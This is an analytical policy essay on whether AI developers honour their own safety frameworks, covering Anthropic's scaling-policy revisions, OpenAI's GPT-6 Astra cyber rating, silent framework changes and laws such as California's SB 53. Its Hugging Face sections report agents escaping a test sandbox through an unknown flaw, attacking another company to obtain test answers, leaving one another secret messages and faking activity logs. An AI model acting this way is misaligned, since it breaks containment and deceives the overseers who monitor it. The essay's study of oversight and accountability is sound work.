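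Much of this information already exists. Google scored its products' readiness on matters such as fairness and child safety, so an investigator could look up which products launched with scores below the usual standard. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic's specialist teams wrote a report on the model's dangerous capabilities, another team wrote a critique, and both documents went to the chief executive and the official responsible for the company's safety policy. OpenAI's post on sycophancy is the nearest public equivalent, since it gives the evidence on both sides, the decision and the reason for it. But OpenAI wrote it after an embarrassing failure, and one account of that kind can't show how the company decides when nothing goes wrong.

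Companies would have a reason to resist keeping better records. Platformer notes that when ethics staff describe a risk in writing, the document can hurt the company if it comes out in a lawsuit. Managers who know that an investigator will read every record may ask staff to raise problems in conversation instead. An investigator would therefore have to interview testers too, and should look more closely at any company that has had many major launches but no recorded objections.

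## Whether companies keep to their own danger thresholds

In most of the cases above, nobody had written down in advance what a bad finding should lead to, so managers were free to weigh it against the launch date. A safety framework is supposed to prevent that by having the company commit to a response before any of its models has the dangerous capability. Critics expect companies to keep such commitments while that is easy, and to rewrite them once keeping them would mean losing sales or their lead over a competitor. In 2025 and 2026 several models reached a threshold, or came close enough for the developer to act, so there is now some evidence for both sides.

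### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally sorted safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. In May 2025, Anthropic turned on the stronger Level 3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4, including filters against weapons questions. It has since written that it managed this alone and at a reasonable cost. Apollo's advice against deploying an early version of that model was a separate matter.

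The threshold did affect how Anthropic released the model, and the company acted before it was sure the model had crossed it. But as far as outsiders know, the safeguards were ready in time, so Anthropic never had to choose between following its policy and launching the model.

Anthropic also narrowed the standard in the month it first had to meet it. Level 3 included protecting the model from theft, and the policy had previously made an exception for only one kind of insider, highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a revision of 14 May 2025 extended the exception to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that attackers were more likely to trick the public model into giving dangerous answers than to get an employee to steal it. This reasoning is plausible, and Anthropic published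 the new text with the changes marked. Still, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic could have met the older standard on time.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic gave up more in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model, from most customers. It did so on its own judgement, not because a threshold required it. Williams and Freund note that the version of the policy then in force no longer mentioned cyber operations, and that earlier versions had listed them only as a capability Anthropic was assessing. The decision is good evidence that a company will sometimes hold a product back, but it doesn't show that a published threshold can make it do so.

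It also left Anthropic free to decide when to relax the restriction. In June, Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. The policy had no cyber threshold, so readers had no published standard for judging whether the new version was safe enough.

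### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the best example of a company following its own threshold. OpenAI's framework, first published in December 2023, has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

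OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI tightened security around the model, monitored its use inside the company, and paused any internal work on it that did not yet meet the stricter rules. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing down one of its own models over cyber risks.

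In further tests, Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. The model might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the host computer. Based on these results, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, and the company released the model two days later.

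Part of the slowdown had a different cause. OpenAI's agents had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during a test of their hacking ability. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks afterwards, including some of Astra's.

| Step | Reason |
| --- | --- |
| Two-week pause in some advanced training | Hugging Face incident |
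| Longer hold on large training runs for future versions of Astra, until 28 August | Mainly new security rules after the incident |
| Pause in internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter controls, from 7 August | Threshold |
| Delay to parts of Astra's development and release | Threshold |
| Limits on advanced cybersecurity work at the release on 3 September | Threshold |

The two causes overlapped. Axios reports that in the same week, before the Astra announcement, OpenAI staff told a security conference that the company was slowing research to improve security. Some of the delay would therefore probably have happened without a threshold. An incident also tests a company differently from a high test score, because after a break-in at another firm OpenAI had lawyers, customers and officials to worry about, while only its own framework obliged it to act on a score.

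The release came 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI never published the date it had planned, so outsiders can't tell how many of those days were due to the threshold. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI warned other customers that its checks might interrupt harmless tasks, including some unrelated to security. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), monitoring the model whenever it used tools also took significant computing power. OpenAI accepted these drawbacks because of a threshold it had published well before it built the model.

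But OpenAI also decided when its safeguards were good enough, since its framework allows a release once they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In one set of tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had further filters behind Astra, but *Path to Astra* doesn't give a minimum refusal rate for release. OpenAI also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

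### Restriction as marketing

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Mythos Preview had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape", which could serve as a warning or an advertisement. The suspicion that Anthropic's warnings about Mythos were also advertising applies to OpenAI's Astra too, since the announcement of its Critical rating is also a list of the model's achievements.

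A more striking example came on 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, when Amodei announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened. Investors evidently did not expect the delay to do much damage. The delay may not have caused the rise, though, because rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

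Anthropic has always intended its caution to benefit the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had made them choose Anthropic. Almost every time, he writes, other companies become more interested in that practice. If he is right, a restriction can both bring good publicity and protect people.

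It is more useful to ask whether the company gave up anything it would have kept if its warnings were only advertising. OpenAI limited Astra's use for work that security professionals would have paid for, when it could have announced that the model was dangerous and still sold its full abilities to every customer. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead. Sales forecasts from before each restriction would show how much revenue. It would also help to know whether companies lift restrictions when their safeguards improve or when a rival starts selling something similar.

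### Anthropic's old promise to pause

Limiting access and delaying a launch by a few weeks are fairly easy compared with stopping for as long as necessary. Anthropic had also promised to stop for as long as necessary, but it withdrew that promise before any situation required it to stop.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards to keep the risks acceptable. The 2023 version stated in bold type that this implied a pause whenever the company's models advanced faster than its safety procedures. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the commitment.

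The old promise had always had an exception. In the 2023 version, it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, made it much broader. Anthropic might now lower its safeguards if another company had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then have to admit how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate them.

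Anthropic justified dropping the promise by arguing that pausing alone could leave everyone less safe. If it stopped for a year because it could not yet secure a dangerously capable model, and its rivals carried on, the public would soon face the same danger from companies with weaker protections. Anthropic would also have fallen behind, leaving it less able to do safety research on the most advanced models or to influence policy.

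The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that rivals would not slow down and that Anthropic is more careful than they are, and both assumptions are hard to check. Campos had already complained in 2023 that every company believes it is more careful than its rivals. Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation "has not yet arisen". Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real, but they point out that if only regulation can solve it, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation than it was.

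Anthropic had other reasons too. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it had supported also gave ambiguous results. By the time such trials ended, the company had more powerful models. Some of the safeguards it expected to need at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited the research institute RAND, which had concluded that nobody could yet protect a model from a top-priority operation by the most capable foreign intelligence services.

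Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Several of Anthropic's earlier commitments moved into the second group.

| Question | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What happens if safeguards aren't ready? | Anthropic pauses, unless it uses the exception | Anthropic makes no general promise to pause |
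| Will it keep the Level 3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons? | Yes | Yes, whatever competitors do |
| Must it protect future models from theft by governments? | Yes, at higher levels | Only a recommendation for the industry |
| What if a model could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic? | Anthropic must explain how it has made the risks acceptable | The threshold no longer exists, and the next one is much higher |
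| What does it publish about overall risk? | Summaries of reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months |

Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two cases. If it is about to build one that crosses its highest threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that the model is safe. It makes a similar promise for when all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures. In both cases a delay would put Anthropic at relatively little disadvantage, because its rivals would be far behind or under similar constraints. These conditions fit what critics expected of thresholds, but they also follow from the argument about collective action.

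### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke a promise that people had relied on when making important decisions. He quotes an exchange in which someone complained that the policy didn't specify when Anthropic would pause, and Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He thinks this helped them justify working there.

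In Anthropic's defence, the policy had always allowed for revisions, and the exception was public. Williams and Freund reply that many people took the pledge to be binding and that Anthropic did not correct them. Almost none of the critics wanted the company to pause merely because it had once said it would. Habryka thought that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company responsible for breaking its word. Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it needed to use it.

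This matters for the other companies' frameworks too. A company can have good reasons to rewrite an unworkable promise, but readers who know that promises can be rewritten have less reason to rely on the next one.

### Risk Reports and GovAI's verdict

Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to explain itself more fully. A system card covers one model, while a Risk Report covers all the models Anthropic sells and any internal ones it thinks pose significantly greater risks. In each Risk Report, Anthropic has to state how serious the remaining risks are, why the benefits justify them, and where it has departed from the safeguards it described last time. If it thinks a model is dangerous, it has to say so even when rival models are just as dangerous.

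In Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, the chapter on models that might act against their developers sets out its argument in eight numbered claims, such as that the expected harm from known misbehaviour is low. A critic can therefore say which step is wrong. This format is a serious answer to Stein-Perlman's 2025 complaint that readers couldn't follow how companies got from scores to conclusions.

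But the policy doesn't require Anthropic to stop a release because of a bad Risk Report. Anthropic's chief executive and another senior official decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the idea that competitors are adding most of the risk, the board and a separate trust that oversees the company must also approve the report.

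Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal system that finds ways around Anthropic's weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders the company pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic judged the result itself, but the goal was specific enough that the company could have failed to meet it.

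Williams and Freund, of GovAI, an AI policy research centre, began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive. They think that losing the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have alarmed governments in a way that another report will not. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought it better to admit this than to keep a promise that nobody would follow. They still worry that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to black out. Their verdict is fair, but it depends on their guess that the old pledge would never have worked. Someone who thinks there was a one-in-four chance of Anthropic pausing would see version 3.0 as a much greater loss.

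### The threshold Anthropic reached in November

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Some changes made it stricter. The trust gained the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers, and Anthropic now has to disclose when it has redacted something. Another change allowed fewer staff to see the fully unredacted reports.

The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research was the hardest part to write. Under one of its two tests, AI capabilities have to improve at twice the normal rate, probably because of automation. In the policy's example, threefold gains in computing power and algorithms combine to make a ninefold gain in a normal year. At twice that rate, one year would bring two years of progress, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

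The July revision settled how Anthropic would treat AI tools that only offset a slowdown. If progress would have fallen to half its old rate without the tools, but they kept it at the old rate, they would have doubled the speed of progress. Anthropic would still not count the threshold as crossed, because the trend would not be speeding up. This is defensible, since the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration, but it means AI could be responsible for half of all progress without crossing the threshold.

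Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes what happened next. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, which had seen the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures. METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. On 10 November, in the documents for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what its current models had done. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

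This counts in Anthropic's favour in one way. The company could have waited for more data, and few outsiders could have objected, because 1.97 is so close to 2. It declared the threshold met anyway, just before it sold shares to the public. Karnofsky had predicted that companies would find it easier to admit such things once the penalty was smaller, and by then it was. The policy now calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive records of the company's internal AI development, tests of the model's behaviour and a Risk Report with outside review, but it does not require Anthropic to stop or delay anything.

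Twenty days later Anthropic did delay the first stage of training for its next model, until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the decision proactive and said that no security incident had prompted it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes it as a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which would be a greater sacrifice. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company could extend the delay if "we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress".

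The timing suggests that meeting the threshold may have influenced the decision, and the extra security work is the kind the policy calls for. But the delay is voluntary, and Anthropic can end it at any time. The delay also fits awkwardly with the company's position in June. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports its view that a pause by one company would mostly give the lead to whoever kept going. Six weeks may be short enough for Anthropic to avoid that. Amodei also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help build better ones. He proposed a longer legal waiting period for everyone, of perhaps 60 to 90 days. The gap between those figures gives a rough idea of how much caution Anthropic is willing to exercise alone.

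### Changes that companies didn't point out

Most frameworks change with much less publicity than Anthropic's. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every available public version of 12 companies' frameworks and traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the company had to do, for instance by raising a threshold or turning "must" into "may".

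Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, would learn about each change. The company could have announced the change and its direction, mentioned only the general kind of commitment involved, or said nothing that would identify the change. The "silent revision rate" is the share of material changes that the account fails to identify. A general mention counts as identifying the change under the lenient standard but not under the strict one.

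In the eight pairs for which the company had published an account, there were 392 material changes. Companies had said nothing about 118 and had mentioned another 134 only in general terms:

strict rate = (118 + 134) / 392 = 64%

lenient rate = 118 / 392 = 30%

Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research used to refer to progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from the rates of 2020 to 2024. The new version dropped the number and the dates and referred only to "historical rates", while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling research and access by outsiders and governments. In the next version of its safety policy, this became optional, and none of the 12 items in the changelog mentioned the change.

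Across all 12 pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them, or moved them into another document. If the 173 new commitments are also counted, that share falls to slightly under half of all material changes. A framework could therefore lose many old commitments and still gain enough new ones to be stricter overall. Anthropic's version 3.0 had 56 weakenings, 4 strengthenings and 26 additions, so it is not an obvious example. Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy with most of its revisions, but did not publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision.

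On the strict standard, companies also failed to identify a larger share of the weakenings (70%) than of the strengthenings (52%). Zhu thinks this fits decoupling, because an organisation that displays its procedures to outsiders has reason to advertise what it adds and say less about what it loosens. Zhu doesn't accuse anyone of hiding changes on purpose, since changelog writers may simply be keen on the new parts.

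A Claude model made the first judgement on all 710 commitments and Zhu reviewed the doubtful ones, but no other person checked the results independently. On a sample of 50, the judgements of two other Claude models matched Zhu's almost completely on which changes were material. They matched much less on which changes the company had properly announced, mostly because it is hard to say when a general mention is enough. Their strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, against Zhu's 58%. The lenient figure of 30% is more reliable because it doesn't depend on that distinction. When Zhu counted whole sections of the frameworks instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

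Even the lower figures are a problem for anyone who uses these documents to hold a company to its commitments. But Zhu studied only the wording, and a company might still follow the old version of a rule it has loosened, or ignore a strict rule it has kept. Many of the commitments also concern matters such as governance, so the 75% doesn't mean that three-quarters of the changes made it easier to release a dangerous model.

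### What would settle the dispute

Companies could record each major model's planned release date with an outside body before running the final tests, so that outsiders can tell whether safety concerns delayed it. The threshold and the Hugging Face incident together delayed Astra by about three weeks if OpenAI had meant to release it in the second week of August, but hardly at all if it had always meant to release it in early September, regardless of what OpenAI announced.

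For every threshold that a company has changed, an investigator could also compare the day its staff first saw evidence that a model was approaching the threshold with the day the company rewrote it. Zhu's collection already gives the date and direction of each change. If companies mostly loosened thresholds shortly before their models reached them, that would be strong evidence that companies weaken thresholds when keeping to them becomes burdensome. If the changes were spread evenly, or came mostly after a model had crossed the threshold and the company had met its obligations, the companies' explanation that they were learning from experience would be more convincing.

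The hardest test would be a model that crosses a threshold when its safeguards are months from ready and a competitor is already selling something as good. Astra came closest, but OpenAI needed only a few weeks to prepare the safeguards. Mowshowitz has promised to admit he was wrong about Anthropic if it pauses for an extended period and sacrifices something important by doing so. A six-week delay that coincided with a rise in the share price probably doesn't qualify. It would be much better evidence if Anthropic extended the delay in January while OpenAI trained a more powerful model. If Anthropic starts training on schedule, outsiders won't know whether the security work succeeded or the company ran out of patience, unless it publishes beforehand the standard that work has to meet.

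## Laws that hold companies to their documents

Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and it can seek penalties from those that don't. Before then, a company that broke its own framework risked little more than its reputation.

A law can require a company to publish a document, to make it truthful, to follow the plan in it, or to meet an outside standard. Each duty is stricter than the one before. For the medicines assistant that gave 6 wrong doses in 100 questions, a duty to publish would force the company to release a figure. A duty to tell the truth would stop it from reporting 3 wrong doses instead of 6. If the company's plan ruled out launching with more than 2 wrong doses, a duty to follow the plan would block the launch, but the company could have avoided this by putting 10 in the plan, or no number at all. Only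 an outside standard would prevent the company from choosing its own limit.

| Law | Publish | Tell the truth | Follow own plan | Meet an outside standard | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York State's RAISE Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful models | Mostly to the regulator | Yes, to the regulator | In effect, for companies that sign the Code of Practice | Partly | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
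| New York City's hiring-audit law | Yes | Not specifically | No | An outside audit, but no pass mark | Enforced since July 2023 |
| Consumer and securities law | Only for companies selling shares to the public | Yes | Only if breaking the plan makes a statement misleading | No | Long in force |

### SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million a year (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law would not cover a dangerous model trained with less computing power, so a state department must recommend every year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions.

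A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages models that only its own staff use. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The company sets its own thresholds, but it is legally required to comply with whatever it writes in the framework.

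A company covered by the law must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the part that outside evaluators played. A system card with this information is enough. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety report. Such a delay would now break the law if the model used enough computing power to be covered. It is less clear whether GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released without its own card in March 2026, needed a report, because it seems only to run another model several times. Each company also decides when a modification is large enough to require a new report, and its framework must explain how it decides.

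Companies can still rewrite their frameworks. They have 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification, so a change can take effect before the public hears about it. The law doesn't require a list of changes, and companies' own accounts of past revisions have often left out important changes.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a company is following its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report incidents and avoid false statements, but the penalty clause covers only large developers.

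The weakest part of SB 53 is verification. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on news reports, tips from staff and the Attorney General's suspicions. Companies can black out trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years, which would at least help a later investigator.

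Tips from staff depend on protection from retaliation. SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues, but only if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. If a protected employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

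These rules probably wouldn't protect Shane Jones, the Microsoft engineer who complained about Copilot Designer's images, because offensive pictures aren't a catastrophic risk. They also don't protect employees who go to a journalist, as some Google employees did over Bard. Other employees who report a breach of SB 53 can rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 began within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the company's framework, meaning OpenAI thought it might enable significant harm through hacking. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, then accused OpenAI of breaking the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's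 new AI safety law*).

The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards for any model with a high cybersecurity rating. These safeguards are meant to prevent the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do, and are separate from the filters that stop customers from using a model to hack. The group said OpenAI didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place before the release, which came a month after SB 53 made the framework binding.

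OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it also called the wording "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify the clause in the system card it published with the model, where it wrote that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said its tests had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute tests while it developed better ones.

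Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped international benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the clause was unclear, OpenAI should have rewritten it before the release.

OpenAI's reading makes some sense as policy, because a model that can't work alone for long has fewer chances to sabotage anything. But it's a poor defence of the process. Someone who had read only the framework would not have known about the second condition until the day the model came out. OpenAI also decided whether the model met that condition, using tests it admitted were imperfect.

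The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing state law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Six months later Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. As far as outsiders could tell, nobody had settled what the clause required.

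A court would have to decide whether the system card explained the framework or changed it. If it changed the framework, OpenAI might also have had to publish a revised version and a justification within 30 days. The good-faith exception probably wouldn't end the case, because it applies to misleading statements and not to the separate duty to comply. Even if OpenAI sincerely believed its reading, the court would still have to decide what the framework meant.

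Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described SB 53 as requiring companies to adopt a voluntary plan of their choice, be honest about it and not violate it. A company with a vague plan can meet that standard much more easily than one with a precise plan, even if its models are no safer. Courts often read an unclear contract against the side that wrote it, but SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks. Adding one would give companies a reason to write clearly, though it might also give them a reason to promise less.

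### Why the Hugging Face attack didn't count

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, state officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in.

OpenAI had switched off its models' usual safety filters for a hacking test. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, which draws on OpenAI's account, the models were supposed to reach the internet only through one internal service that fetched software. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which discovered it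 before OpenAI did.

The law has four definitions of a critical safety incident:

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The Hugging Face attack |
| --- | --- |
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (its trained parameters), causing death or injury | Nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | The agents reached five customer datasets, far from 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage |
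| A developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour | Arguable |

The law excludes tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI was testing hacking, so KQED overstates this when it reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. According to Mission Local, the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which sounds like deceiving the people monitoring them. One could therefore argue that the incident met the last definition, if it also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators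 on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

Anthropic had similar incidents. Kyla Guru of Anthropic said at the same hearing that the company had reviewed 141,000 of its own test logs after OpenAI's disclosure (transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). It found three cases where somebody had connected a test environment to the internet by mistake and its models had got into real organisations' systems. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover these incidents either.

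The public would not have learned much from a report to the state anyway. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027. People learned far more from what Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose.

A company can break the law in an incident it doesn't have to report. SB 53 requires a framework to cover the risk that models used internally will get around oversight. If OpenAI's framework promised controls that its staff then failed to apply, the company could be liable even though nobody was hurt. But the Attorney General would first have to find out, and the reporting duty is one of the few ways the state would learn of such a failure.

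Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that he believed his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024 after OpenAI and other technology companies opposed it.

### The changes OpenAI asked for

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that on 21 August OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for potentially serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could bypass "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

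That definition fits the Hugging Face attack. It doesn't obviously fit what happened inside OpenAI, because the victim there was OpenAI itself and not a third party. Yet agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems there, according to the state's later lawsuit. A model that takes over its developer's computers could be at least as alarming as one that steals test answers from another company.

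Critics questioned OpenAI's motives. The company had not supported SB 53 until Newsom signed it, and it made its request in the last days of the legislative session, when it wasn't clear that legislators could still act. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the new duties could burden smaller developers and so shield OpenAI from competition, though he also thought the protections might be necessary. The present revenue limit weakens the objection about competition, because it would exempt most start-ups from the main duties.

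Whatever the motive, the proposal would fix a real gap. In November the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) still listed giving the government enough information about serious incidents among the things California needed to do. The report defends the basic design of SB 53, in which the state trusts companies to choose how they manage risk, makes them disclose the evidence and lets public bodies verify it. On this view the law mainly gathers evidence for later rules, so it fails seriously when the state never learns of an incident.

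### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The version the legislature first passed would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That would have let a court judge a release by an outside standard, though a vague one, regardless of what the company's own framework allowed. Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to SB 53.

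The amended act requires large developers to publish and follow a framework. They will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's 15 days, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee these developers. The office may matter more than the higher penalties because reading the documents will be someone's regular job.

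Illinois has passed a similar law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The Next Web reports that the New York and Illinois laws have stronger requirements than California's and that OpenAI backed both. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the Trump administration has been trying to stop states from regulating AI on their own.

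### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closer to an outside standard. Since 2 August 2025, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have had to run evaluations that include adversarial testing, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market by 2 August 2025.

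The act doesn't specify how small a risk has to be. Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice from July 2025, which companies can sign to help show that they are complying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that signs the safety chapter writes a framework, sets measurable levels of risk, decides in advance which levels it will accept, and goes ahead with a model only if it stays within them. It sends a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The public may see only a summary.

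So European companies also largely set their own thresholds, but the regulator doesn't have to accept them. California's Attorney General can punish OpenAI for breaking its framework but not for having a weak one, whereas the AI Office can object that the framework itself leaves too much risk. If a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex arose in Europe now, the Office could demand the internal documents and test the model or appoint experts to do so. It could also reject the company's interpretation of the disputed clause as unsafe, without first proving that interpretation wrong.

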